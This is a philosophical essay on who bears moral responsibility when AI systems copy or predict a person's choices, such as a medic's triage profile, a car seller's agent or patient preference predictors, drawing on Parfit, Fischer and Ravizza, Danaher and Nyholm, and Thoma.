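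But the case for ownership depends on control. Jurcys and colleagues take three conditions from property law: the thing owned must be clearly defined, the owner must have exclusive control of it, and it must have value to the owner. A car owner who keeps a personal agent in private storage and holds the only password might meet all three. The medic doesn't have exclusive control, because the army holds the profile and runs the system. Jurcys and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility becomes unclear when people lack meaningful control over the creation or use of their twins.

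Other papers discuss technology that becomes part of how a person thinks. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. He starts wearing a helmet that detects emotion in faces and voices, and learns to use its signals when deciding what to do. They argue that Riku becomes responsible for his behaviour in a range of situations where he previously wasn't.

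The helmet extends Riku's agency because he uses it while making his own decisions. It is nothing like him, and it helps because it does something he can't do. Telakivi and colleagues contrast such devices, which have no autonomy of their own, with autonomous systems such as delivery robots. A triage system that runs while the medic is elsewhere is much more like the robot. The helmet would be the better comparison if the medic were at the post after a twenty-hour shift and used the profile to check their own tired judgment.

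Even a device that someone uses all day can take over their decisions. Another character, Reko, relies on an assistant to organise his life until his choices come from the device instead of him. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that this undermines his moral agency.

Karpus and Strasser start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, beliefs, desires and traits that link a person at one time to a person at another. These links come in degrees, so a replica that preserves a few of them might extend a "sliver" of someone's personhood, though perhaps only if the replica is conscious. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* also allows that digital copies may not literally extend personhood on the dominant philosophical accounts.

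Even the strongest possible links to a copy would not make the person copied responsible for what the copy does later. Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller and builds an exact replica somewhere else, and he also considered cases in which one person has two successors. Suppose the machine copies the medic on Monday without harming the original, and on Tuesday the replica treats a friend ahead of a dying stranger while the original is asleep at home. Both may have to answer for what the medic did before Monday, since each is linked to that earlier person. But those links don't make the original, who did nothing on Tuesday, responsible for the replica's choice. If an exact replica wouldn't make the medic responsible, a profile with a few of the medic's attributes wouldn't either.

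The phrase "digital twin" makes this easy to miss. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, point out that twins are two separate individuals who are very alike. They distinguish three things people could mean when they call a personalised language model someone's twin:

| Reading | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Behaviourist | Give answers that people who know the person would take for theirs |
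| Representational | Also draw on the information that shaped the person, and act as one consistent agent in every part of life |
| Phenomenal | Also experience things much as the person does |

Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems fail on all three readings. Their evidence on the behaviourist reading is rather thin, because they rely mainly on a model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably tell his answers to ten questions from the model's. But Karpus and Strasser, writing about the same study, emphasise how difficult even the experts found it, and say that people without a background in philosophy did no better than chance. The model, which Strasser helped to build, was based on GPT-3 and is now very old, so a current one might well pass.

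The objection about reasons is stronger. A model might correctly predict that Parfit enjoyed photography on the basis that many people like him do, when he had come to love it on trips to Venice. Annoni and colleagues think that a true twin must give the right answer for the right reason. Expression seems to require this as well. If the triage system puts the soldier first because most medics in its data would, the ranking matches the experienced medic's loyalty but doesn't express it.

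The likeness view would fail even if better technology solved that problem. A copy that satisfied even the phenomenal reading would be a conscious being with the medic's outlook, and we would have good reason to blame that being rather than the medic for what it did, just as we hold human twins responsible for their own actions and not each other's.

### Whether a copied mechanism is one's own

Fischer and Ravizza base responsibility on control instead of expression. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) illustrates this kind of control with a driver who steers a car to the right in the normal way, unaware that the steering is faulty and that the car would have gone right even if they had tried to turn left. The driver couldn't have made the car go left but still guided it to the right, which Fischer calls guidance control. He argues that responsibility requires guidance control but not the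 ability to do otherwise.

The medic's excuse is that they didn't guide anything. Being unable to prevent the ranking isn't enough to excuse them, since Fischer's driver couldn't have prevented the right turn either and isn't excused. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza describe a sailor who knows that the rudder has broken through no fault of their own, and who is therefore passive about where the boat goes. The medic was even less involved in the ranking than the sailor is in the boat's course.

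Guidance control requires that the mechanism producing an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. In *Taking Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) argue that a mechanism becomes someone's own partly through a process of taking responsibility for it. Roughly, people come to see themselves as agents whose choices make a difference, and as fair targets for praise, resentment and blame.

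Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an action comes about, and a defender of the likeness view can use this broad definition to support their case. The medic took responsibility long ago for acting on their own practical reasoning. If a copy reasons in the same way, perhaps the medic has already taken responsibility for actions that come from the copy's reasoning too.

Existing triage systems don't reason the way the person they copy does. A medic at the post might notice that the stranger is a terrified teenager, or remember a promise, and change their mind. A system that only compares scores on four attributes can't change its decision unless the scores change. A better copy might be able to, but the argument would still fail, because sharing a way of reasoning doesn't make people responsible for each other's decisions. Two neighbours may both act on ordinary practical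 reasoning, and each may have taken responsibility for doing so, but neither is to blame when the other cheats on their taxes. The reasoning someone owns must therefore be the reasoning they carry out themselves.

In *Responsibility and History* (2012), Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility is an essentially historical notion, so it also depends on how a mechanism came to be there. They therefore object to theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's, which they call "mesh" theories because they base responsibility on a fit between someone's desires at different levels, or between their values and their motives. Their objection is that a neurosurgeon could secretly create the right fit by operating on someone's brain. The philosopher Michael Bratman replied that the surgeon would have done something wrong but might still have created a responsible agent, as long as the new desires responded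 to reasons.

Suppose the surgeon copies the experienced medic's loyalties into the junior medic's brain, and the junior medic then treats the soldier first. Bratman could hold the junior medic responsible. Fischer and Ravizza would probably excuse the junior medic and blame the surgeon. Neither view gives a reason to blame the experienced medic, whose loyalties were only copied.

Fischer and Ravizza, much like Sartorio, allow that an earlier choice can make someone responsible for what follows, as when a person chooses to drink and later can't control what they do. The medic's decision to take part might work the same way. If so, that decision makes the medic responsible, and the AI's likeness to the medic matters mainly because it helps to show what the medic should have expected.

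### The sister who always guesses right

An example without technology makes it easier to see what likeness leaves out. Your sister knows you so well that she can predict every choice you make. While you are asleep, your cousin texts to ask for a loan to cover the rent. Your sister correctly predicts that you would refuse, so she uses your phone to say no in your name, and your cousin loses the flat.

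You would have sent the same message, perhaps word for word, but the cousin can't blame you for refusing the loan, because you didn't refuse it and had no chance to reconsider. If the cousin hears the whole story, they have a complaint against your sister. They have also learned something true about you that may reasonably hurt them, and they could ask why you would have said no.

The refusal would not be yours even if there were no other person, like the sister, to take the blame. A faulty phone might reply to the cousin with an old message in which you refused to lend money to somebody else, and by chance it might say exactly what you would have written. Nobody would have chosen to refuse the cousin, including you.

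If you wake up, read the message and decide to do nothing, you are refusing from then on, because you know about the request and can still help.

Real systems are much less accurate than this sister, as the tests of treatment predictions showed. If a perfect prediction of your choice doesn't make you the one who chose, making real systems more accurate won't either.

### Authorisation and likeness

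Authorisation and likeness are easy to confuse because people usually set up personal agents for themselves, so the two often occur together. The table separates them using variations on the seller case. "Authorised" means the car owner let the system act for them.

| | Close copy | Poor copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The owner's agent hides the gearbox fault, as the owner would. The habit and the decision to delegate are both attributable to the owner, who is answerable for both, and accountable for the harm if they should have foreseen it. | The owner's agent invents a service history, which the owner would never do. Only the decision to delegate is attributable to the owner, who is answerable for it and accountable for any carelessness. |
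| **Not authorised** | A dealer secretly trains an agent on the owner's emails and uses it to sell the dealer's cars. It hides faults, as the owner would. The habit is attributable to the owner, who is answerable for having it but not accountable for the sales. | The dealer's agent threatens buyers, which the owner would never do. Nothing it does is attributable to the owner, who is neither answerable nor accountable. |

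A copy's likeness to its owner reveals something about the owner's character, but the owner is connected to the sale by authorising it. A close copy made without authorisation may reveal a fault that the person has never acted on or has worked hard to control. For example, someone who knows they are tempted to deceive buyers might always sell through an honest friend. A copy that had the same temptation but sold directly to buyers would make them look worse than they are.

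An owner who authorised the system is still responsible for a good deal, even if the system does not resemble them. They may owe the buyer compensation for the invented service history, since under agency law people can be liable for what their agents do without being to blame.

The experienced medic falls between the two rows. They agreed to the copying but couldn't deploy the system, direct it or switch it off, so they are answerable for letting the army use their priorities. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew. A medic bears some blame for the stranger's death if they knew they favoured their own unit and kept quiet when the army proposed to use the profile at a post that treats everyone. They bear hardly any if researchers had told them only that the study was about how medics make decisions.

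### People copied without their consent

If likeness were enough to establish responsibility, anyone could make another person responsible for a harm by copying them accurately. A rival could train an agent on the car owner's public posts and use it to deal with buyers. The owner would be blamed for what it did, and their only defence would be that the copy was inaccurate. But a more accurate copy takes more from the owner and so gives them a stronger complaint against the rival.

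Karpus and Strasser find it especially worrying to blame living people for what unauthorised replicas of them do. They suggest that a person may not be responsible for an event just because their personhood is causally connected to it. The example of the sister's text message supports this suggestion. Your character helped to cause the refusal, because she based her prediction on it, but you were asleep.

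Finding out about a copy can create new responsibilities, as it did for the owner who kept the money after learning how the agent had sold the car. An owner who discovers the dealer's agent and lets it run in return for a share of the profits is no longer just a victim. *Responsibility beyond Control* distinguishes being responsible for what happens in future from taking on that responsibility. For example, a medic whom the army had copied in secret might volunteer to help correct the profile, which would be admirable but wouldn't be an admission of guilt for the earlier rankings.

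### Old profiles and edited data

Annoni and colleagues point out that a trained language model, unlike a person, stays the same until someone updates it. Suppose the medic spends three years in a civilian hospital after answering the army's questions, and comes to think that favouring one's own unit is indefensible. The system may be an excellent copy of the medic as they were, but it still puts soldiers from the unit first.

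Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who wants his values to govern what happens to his land, even if he later abandons them. He expects to inherit the land and plans to give it to the peasants. Because he is afraid of losing his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man to whom she made the promise.

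A stored profile is a bit like the document the nobleman signed to bind his later self, but the medic made no such commitment. The ranking also doesn't express what the medic now values. On a control-based view, the medic's responsibility depends on whether they could have had the profile changed. If they know it is still in use and could withdraw it by email, they bear some responsibility for leaving it there, even though it is no longer like them. If they asked the army to remove it and the army refused, they have done what they could.

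People can also make a copy inaccurate on purpose. Annoni and colleagues note that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded, so that the data show a "curated" self. Suppose the medic would hang back from danger but wants to look brave, and so answers every question about danger as though they would run towards it. A junior medic follows the system's advice, approaches a leaking truck and is badly burned. The system is a poor copy because the first medic lied, and that medic is more to blame than if they had told the truth.

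Some curating is honest. The car owner might remove every email in which they kept quiet about a fault, so that the agent won't learn to do the same. This also makes the copy less accurate, but if the agent hides the gearbox fault anyway, the owner has a better defence than someone who handed over everything without thinking about it. In both examples, we judge people by what they did to the data and why they did it.

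### When copying someone is permissible

The most developed account of proper authorisation that Karpus and Strasser discuss comes from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who write about "digital duplicates", partial copies of real people that can act with some independence. They propose that creating and using a duplicate is permissible if five conditions are all met. They don't claim that breaking a condition is always wrong, or that a permissible duplicate is always a good idea.

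The person must give informed consent to the copying and to how others use the copy. They need to know who is making it and why, and they should be able to try it before anyone else relies on it. They can withdraw at any time, and the makers must ask again before changing the copy or its use. A patient who has lost capacity can no longer do any of this, so the only consent available is what they gave while well.

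Good consent procedures protect the person copied, but they can also make that person more responsible. A medic who approves the system after watching it put comrades ahead of worse-injured strangers in a trial run can't later claim not to have known it would do this. Someone who only clicked through a page of terms and conditions could make that claim much more convincingly.

The duplicate must also do some good. Danaher and Nyholm accept even private amusement, but the benefit has to be one that others could recognise as valuable, so a fraudster's profits don't count. The seller's agent meets this condition if it saves the owner an afternoon of answering messages, but not if its only advantage is deceiving buyers more smoothly.

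Anyone who deals with a duplicate must know it is one. A buyer who knew this might ask the agent directly about the gearbox, or insist on talking to the owner. Karpus and Strasser would also have replicas disclose how closely they match the person, though they admit this will be hard to determine.

Danaher and Nyholm expect the requirement to reduce risks to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. By default, they place this burden on whoever has most control over the duplicate's effects, though sometimes it should fall on whoever benefits most or is best able to bear it. As a precaution, the makers of the Dennett model promised that no third party would have access to it and that they would not keep it after Dennett died. They deleted it after his death.

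Finally, nobody should use a duplicate where the real person ought to be present. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening and sends a duplicate to listen instead. Triage doesn't seem to require a particular medic to be present. But if the experienced medic owed the stranger's family an apology, the system couldn't deliver it.

How strict the conditions should be may depend on the setting. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, 2026) treats duplicates as tools for specific contexts and allows the relative weight of concerns such as permission, transparency and authenticity to differ between, say, medicine and entertainment.

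A duplicate that meets every condition can still hurt someone, and Danaher and Nyholm list responsibility gaps among the harms that duplicates may cause. They think these gaps might be easier to close than with other AI systems, because a duplicate is more directly linked to a particular person. But they add that this assumes the person copied was responsible for creating and using the duplicate. In the medic case, the army medical service did both, and the junior medic followed the ranking.

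## The view that the humans who act on the output stay responsible

A third view is that the people who act on a stand-in system's output are responsible for what they do, however closely the system copies somebody else. The system can rank casualties or predict a refusal, but in the medic and patient cases a human still had to act. The junior medic could have treated the stranger first, and the daughter could have asked the doctors to start ventilation. The most careful defenders of this view work in medical ethics, where philosophers and doctors have argued for over a decade about what a family should do with a prediction.

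### Predicting a choice and making one

Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that much of the dispute over preference predictors comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. A prediction is a claim about what the patient would want, while a decision settles what the doctors will do. Makins argues that three prominent objections to predictors count only against letting the output alone determine the decision, and that they support using it as evidence for the humans who decide.

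Doctors already treat most test results this way. A scan may show a tumour almost beyond doubt, but somebody still has to decide whether to operate, and nobody thinks the scanner made that decision. Similarly, a clinician interviewed by Harvard Gazette (2025) says that knowing a patient has less than a 5% chance of surviving isn't enough to know what to do, because facts alone don't settle what ought to be done.

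The comparison with a scan works less well for a preference predictor. Under substituted judgment, the daughter is supposed to choose what her parent would have chosen, so once she accepts the model's prediction, she may seem to have nothing left to decide.

The person who acts on a prediction usually has to judge whether to believe it and whether it answers the right question. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what the patient would have said on the day. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an intravenous drug that would give them everything they care about. Even if the predictor forecast that refusal accurately, the forecast would be a poor reason to withhold the drug.

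Brudney goes further, arguing that in many common situations, asking which treatment the patient would choose may not lead to the morally correct answer (discussed in Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025, *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*). If that's right, the daughter would still have to answer a moral question herself, even if the prediction were perfect.

Earp and colleagues want hospitals to adopt policies under which the family and the medical team remain ultimately responsible for treatment decisions. Kerr and Gruben (2019) explain in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* that the law already generally holds whoever steps in for an incapacitated patient responsible for all of that patient's health care decisions. A policy or statute can assign the daughter this responsibility, but whether she deserves blame for how she handled it depends on what she knew and what she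 could have changed.

### Entrusting someone with the decision

Makins's argument would apply to any competent person present. Um's *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction* gives a reason why the decision should belong to one particular person.

Um argues that a patient who designates a surrogate entrusts the decision to that person, giving them responsibility for the matter and trusting them to take good care of it. When doctors follow the surrogate's decision, they respect the patient's actual choice of who should decide. Following a prediction does not do this, because the prediction concerns a choice the patient never made. People often regard a surrogate instead as what Um calls an "epistemic proxy", someone doctors consult because that person probably knows the patient's preferences best. If that were the surrogate's only role, a better-informed predictor could take it over.

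Suppose a woman has a son who remembers every opinion she has expressed about illness, and a daughter who is worse at guessing what she would want but stays calm and listens. She names the daughter to decide for her. If the daughter then lets her brother decide because his guesses are better, she hasn't done what her mother asked, even if he guesses correctly. The same is true if she lets a model decide.

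The argument applies only to surrogates the patient chose. Wendler estimated, in the interview with Kusterbeck, that only about 20% of people have designated one. For everyone else, clinicians work down a legal list of relatives. A daughter who becomes the surrogate because she is next on the list has the same duties, but they don't come from her parent's trust.

Being entrusted with a decision doesn't entitle the daughter to ignore evidence. Taking good care of something includes finding out about it, so a chosen surrogate who refuses to look at a reliable prediction may be letting the patient down. The parent who gave interviews for the model may well have wanted the daughter both to consult it and to make the decision.

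Surrogates feel strongly that the decision is theirs. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, but 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it. They reasoned that since surrogates have the responsibility, they should also have the authority.

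Patients may not agree. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred whichever procedure predicted their wishes more accurately, even if another would be less stressful for their families. The interviews used a small convenience sample, so the exact proportions mean little. But if responsibility should bring authority, as the surrogates reasoned, then surrogates who lose their authority in practice have a good case for rejecting the responsibility, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep them responsible.

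### Whether the surrogate can still say no

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, think that surrogates would lose this authority if predictors became good enough. They argue that once people knew a model was more accurate than surrogates, it would be unrealistic to expect surrogates to be "able and allowed" to disregard it. The model's prediction would then determine the decision, even if a surrogate formally made it.

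A surrogate might be psychologically unable to disregard the model's prediction. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a family facing an agonising choice may find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Rules and expectations also affect whether a surrogate would be allowed to disregard it. Rahimzadeh, another critic they cite, fears that surrogates who disagree with a prediction would face a greater burden of proof. Courts that rank substituted judgment above best interests could add to this burden, because a hospital might then feel bound to treat an accurate prediction as final. A daughter acting as surrogate would then have to prove the model wrong about her own parent.

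How much a prediction should count against her depends on how much better the model is. Suppose the choice is between yes and no, the model is right 90% of the time, the daughter is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- The model is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all cases.
- She is right and the model is wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of all cases.

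The model is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%, so a daughter with no special evidence would need a good reason to overrule it.

The result is very different with figures like those from the Swiss resuscitation survey. If the model is right 70.6% of the time and she is right 68% of the time, the model is right in only about 53% of their disagreements. That is little better than chance, so it would be unreasonable to make her prove anything.

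Both calculations treat the daughter as an average surrogate, which she isn't if she remembers a relevant conversation from last month. According to Earp and colleagues, *Keeping the humans in the loop*, by Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, defends human surrogates partly because their intimate knowledge of a patient can sometimes give them better insight. A model can be more accurate than surrogates overall and still be the wrong one to follow in a particular disagreement. Starke and Jox move too quickly from a model's general superiority to the claim that nobody could reasonably overrule it.

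But people under pressure don't do these calculations, and Starke and Jox may be right about what would happen on a ward. Kerr and Gruben similarly say that in some specialties it is more honest to describe AI systems as often making doctors' decisions than as supporting them. Neither claim is based on a study of surrogates, and researchers don't yet know how seeing a prediction changes surrogates' accuracy.

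The pressure would probably be greatest in families that disagree. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. If everyone turns to a predictor because they can't agree, its output will settle the dispute, although each of them remains free to reject it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whom Earp and colleagues cite, argue that a predictor used this way should demonstrably outperform surrogates. That seems a minimum, since the family would be using the prediction to decide the matter rather than weighing it with other evidence.

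### The proponents' replies

Riddle, another critic, argues that a predictor's advantages depend on removing clinicians from the process, because a model might avoid the mistakes that panicking humans make only if those humans can't interfere with it. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They say that human involvement may reduce the benefit, but a predictor that only helps people decide could still be worth having.

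They want use of the predictor to be optional. Families should have a say in whether and how to use it, but the default should be to use it if the patient is known to have wanted that. Families who use it should receive counselling about how it works and how its output will count. On the burden of proof, they argue that doctors and relatives already disagree often and have to give reasons, and that a family that doesn't want to argue with a prediction can choose not to consider it.

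This last reply works only before anyone has seen the output. Once the daughter knows that the model predicts a refusal, she can't decide as if she didn't know, and neither can the doctors. If she chooses not to look, the staff may wonder what she is afraid of finding. An anonymous reviewer raised much the same problem with Earp and colleagues, writing that even an optional tool might make surrogates feel obliged to use it, especially when staff are upset by decisions that seem to go against the patient's wishes.

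Earp and colleagues accept this as a possible risk and recommend starting with small, carefully controlled studies that test whether people feel pressure to defer. Such studies suit Starke and Jox's claim because it is a forecast about behaviour. It would help to show surrogates hypothetical cases with some predictions that the researchers know are wrong, and count how many surrogates reject them.

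Disagreement with a prediction might even be useful. Earp and colleagues suggest that it could prompt surrogates to explain their reasoning and notice whether their own feelings, values or finances are influencing them. But this makes sense only if the doctors also question the prediction. Otherwise, only the daughter has to explain herself, which is the unequal burden that Rahimzadeh feared.

### Relief from responsibility and escape from it

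Deciding for someone else can do lasting damage to the person who decides. In research that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of those who made decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

Wendler hopes a predictor would help. A clinician could tell the surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the surrogate has reason to think otherwise. A surrogate who had discussed dialysis with the patient could still object, while one who hadn't could rely on the tool "instead of feeling completely responsible for the decision".

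Starke and Jox see the same distress as a reason for great caution, because people who find a decision painful may be tempted to give it to a machine to avoid responsibility for it. They add that nobody can check an end-of-life decision afterwards, so the people who made it have to live with the responsibility. The lack of a check presumably also makes deferring more tempting, because no one could ever show the daughter that she was wrong to defer.

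Wendler describes a different kind of relief from Starke and Jox. A daughter who believes that she alone caused her parent's death is mistaken. The pneumonia was severe, the doctors shared in the decision, and she did her best with limited evidence. If a prediction helps her see this, it removes guilt that she had no reason to feel. But if she uses it to avoid thinking about what her parent wanted, she has neglected part of her job, even if she feels better.

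Her reasons would help show which of these had happened. She might say that the model drew on interviews her parent gave last year, that the doctors explained how often the model is wrong, and that its prediction fits how her parent talked about a brother's death. In that case, she has made a decision and can answer for it. If she can say only that the model predicted a refusal, she has handed the decision over and is answerable for doing so.

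Howard and colleagues call Wendler's procedure a "soft" default, because the prediction takes effect unless the surrogate objects. A daughter who is exhausted or intimidated can therefore go along with it by saying nothing, which makes it hard to tell whether she agrees. The doctors could keep most of the procedure's benefit by asking her to say in her own words why the plan seems right for her parent.

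The relief is also uncertain. Some surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed didn't want a predictor for themselves because they were sure they knew the patient's wishes. Such confidence seems to protect surrogates from distress, though it is often misplaced. A prediction that contradicted their view might improve the decision but make them feel much worse. One woman, however, thought that knowing the tool drew on other people's experience might reassure surrogates by making them feel less alone.

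Earp and colleagues mention adults who have always deferred to an authoritarian parent and struggle to take charge when the parent loses capacity. They suggest that a P4 could support these adults. It might, but it might also let them go on obeying, now by following a model of the parent.

### An experiment with fewer and fewer options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility is affected when an AI system limits what they can do. They analysed results for 274 participants recruited online. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and handed control to the participant. Six possible actions then appeared on screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

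Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For the others, the system greyed out some actions as unsafe and left four, two or one. Participants later rated how responsible they were on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about the situation. People with two, four or six actions didn't differ significantly from each other. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly across the groups. Faas and colleagues say the same about the AI system's responsibility, although one of their tests found a difference between people with one action and people with six.

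The daughter can accept the prediction or ask for ventilation, but she may not feel as responsible as she would without the model. The system in the experiment removed options, whereas a preference predictor recommends one and leaves the other available. However, an available option may not be a realistic one. Even participants who were offered a single action could reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. If Starke and Jox are right about the pressure on surrogates, overruling an accurate model would be a pseudo-choice too.

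The ratings are also hard to interpret because of the last video. Faas and colleagues wanted everyone to experience at least one failure, so every action in that video led to a crash. Participants with six actions couldn't have prevented it any more than participants with one, but they still felt more responsible. They may have been mistaken about how much control they had. Or they may have been thinking of earlier crashes that were their fault, since people with more than one action made worse decisions in the first nine videos. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

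In either case, feeling responsible is weak evidence of being responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer pseudo-choices so that people keep feeling in charge. A hospital could do the same by asking the daughter to tick "agree" or "disagree" on a form when nobody intends to act on "disagree". She might then feel guilty for years about a decision she had no power to make.

### A daughter who doubts the prediction

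In the original patient case, the daughter agrees with the model. In a variant, she has doubts and the doctors need an answer this evening. Whether she is to blame for what she does next depends on knowledge and control, the two conditions that apply to everyone.

| | To blame for following the prediction, she must have... | To blame for overruling it, she must have... |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Had evidence against it, or known that she could check it and not bothered | Had good reason to think it reliable and no evidence against it |
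| Control | Been able to say no and have the doctors act on it | Been free to accept it, without others pushing her to refuse |

Suppose the interviews are two years old. Last month a friend of the parent recovered after a week on a ventilator, and the parent told the daughter that they would now want to try one. The model has no record of this conversation, so the daughter has the best evidence of what her parent wants, and she knows it. If she says nothing because it is easier to go along with the prediction, and her parent dies, she is seriously at fault.

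Suppose that she has no such memory, only a feeling that the prediction is wrong. She should at least ask what the model learned from, how old that material is, and how often the model is wrong when it predicts a refusal. She should also ask whether her parent talked about an illness they might recover from, or only about being kept alive with no hope. If the answers are reassuring and she accepts the prediction, she isn't to blame even if it was wrong. Others can still ask her why she accepted it, and she can give them good reasons.

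She can't ask those questions if nobody tells her that the model makes mistakes. If a doctor says that "the system has established" what her parent wants and gives her a form to sign, she has little reason to doubt the prediction and may not realize she can reject it. Most of the blame for the decision would then not be hers, even though she signed the form. The doctors also act on the output, and they are better placed than she is to know the model's error rate. If they withhold that information, they can't fairly use her consent to excuse themselves.

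Overruling the model can also be wrong, for example if she has no evidence about her parent's wishes and simply cannot face losing her parent. That is easy to forgive, but she would be putting her own needs first. Psychiatric News reported that surrogates' own values seem to affect their recommendations, so she may not notice that she is doing it. She could check by asking herself whether she would have doubted the model if it had predicted the answer she was hoping for.

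The two mistakes don't have the same consequences. Doctors can usually stop a ventilator after a few days, but they can't bring back a patient who has died without one. If she has serious doubts about the prediction, she can ask for a short trial of ventilation while the family looks for better evidence. She therefore needs less evidence to ask for this delay than to reject the prediction for good, though the delay would still wrong a patient who dreaded machines.

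The junior medic had no such option. There were two casualties and one place, and stopping to ask how the experienced medic weighed loyalty against injury would have deprived somebody of treatment. If the army had said only that the ranking followed an expert's judgment, the junior medic had no reason to suspect that it favoured the unit's own soldiers. But the junior medic could see that the stranger was worse hurt, and a trained medic ought to wonder why the ranking put that patient second. How much the junior medic is to blame depends largely on whether they could have reversed the ranking and knew they could.

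## The view that makers and institutions are responsible

On a fourth view, the people mainly responsible for the death are those at the developer and the army medical service who made the choices behind the system. Before the stranger arrived, they had, among other things, chosen this particular medic as the model, decided which of the medic's leanings to measure, and sent the system to a post that treats soldiers from every unit. The junior medic could reverse the ranking only if the developer had built a way to do it and the medical service had told the staff about it.

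The case for this view rests on the control that makers and institutions have over the system. A junior medic who can take only one of two casualties has perhaps a minute to think, while the developers had months and could test the system on hundreds of invented casualties. The developers and the army are also the only ones who can see patterns across many cases. A medic who sees a soldier ranked ahead of a stranger may assume there was a medical reason, but someone at headquarters with a year of rankings can see whether the system puts the unit's own soldiers first in nearly every close case.

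Another argument is based on luck. Two posts may use the same system in the same way, but only one of them ever receives a soldier and a stranger together. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) discusses a similar argument about self-driving cars by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. They think it is unfair to hold only the unlucky user responsible when the others behaved no differently, and suggest that all the users share responsibility. Thoma notes that holding the company responsible would also avoid the unfairness.

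### The moral proxy problem

The philosopher Johanna Thoma mainly asks how designers should make machines choose. Machines such as self-driving cars act as proxies for humans, but it is often unclear which humans. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A machine could act for a low-level agent, someone who would have faced the choice without the machine, such as the driver. Or it could act for a high-level agent, someone who can control the choices of many machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

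The answer affects both how the machine should choose and who is responsible for its choices, but the people whose point of view the machine takes may not be the people responsible. If designers did their best to match users' values but didn't let users change any settings, the machine would choose from the users' point of view, while most of the responsibility would stay with the designers.

A stand-in system copies one person, but that alone doesn't make it a low-level proxy. In the medic case, the low-level agent is the junior medic, who would have ranked the casualties if there were no system. The system copies the experienced medic, who is neither a user nor a designer. So copying that medic doesn't settle whether the army should think of the ranking as one medic's decision or as a policy for all its posts.

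Thoma argues that this matters most when choices involve risk. People are risk averse if they accept a lower average result to avoid the worst outcomes, for example by taking a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300. In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody, an average of 1.5 people saved. Many people would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral.

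A designer may have to settle 100 such choices at once. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that caution can be reasonable in a single choice but unreasonable as a rule for all of them.

The effect grows with the number of copies. Suppose an army installs one medic's profile at 2,000 posts, and Thoma's choice arises once at each post.

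| What the profile favours | Result at one post | Total saved if the gamble works 50% of the time | Total saved if it really works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certain rescue | 1 saved | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The gamble | 3 saved or none | About 3,000 | About 1,800 |

If the 50% estimate is right, copying a cautious medic's profile to every post leads to about 1,000 more deaths than gambling would. The gamble would almost certainly save between 2,800 and 3,200 people, so there is practically no chance of caution saving more. No decision at any single post was unreasonable, but whoever installed the profile everywhere could have calculated the loss in advance.

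Copying a bold medic can go wrong too, as the last column shows. A medic who has good evidence for the 50% estimate may reasonably take the gamble once. But if the real chance is 30%, a system that repeats the mistake at 2,000 posts will save about 200 fewer people than the certain rescue would have, and it is over 99.9% likely to do worse. Human medics would make different estimates, so they wouldn't all make this mistake.

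Nobody at a single post could detect the error, because one failed rescue would be unsurprising even if the estimate were right. But after 100 attempts, about 30 would have succeeded instead of the expected 50, and chance alone would produce a result that poor less than once in 10,000 sets of 100 attempts. An army that collects the results can therefore find the mistake early. If it never checks them, it is to blame for many of the later deaths, even if the original estimate was reasonable.

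### Whether separate copies avoid the problem

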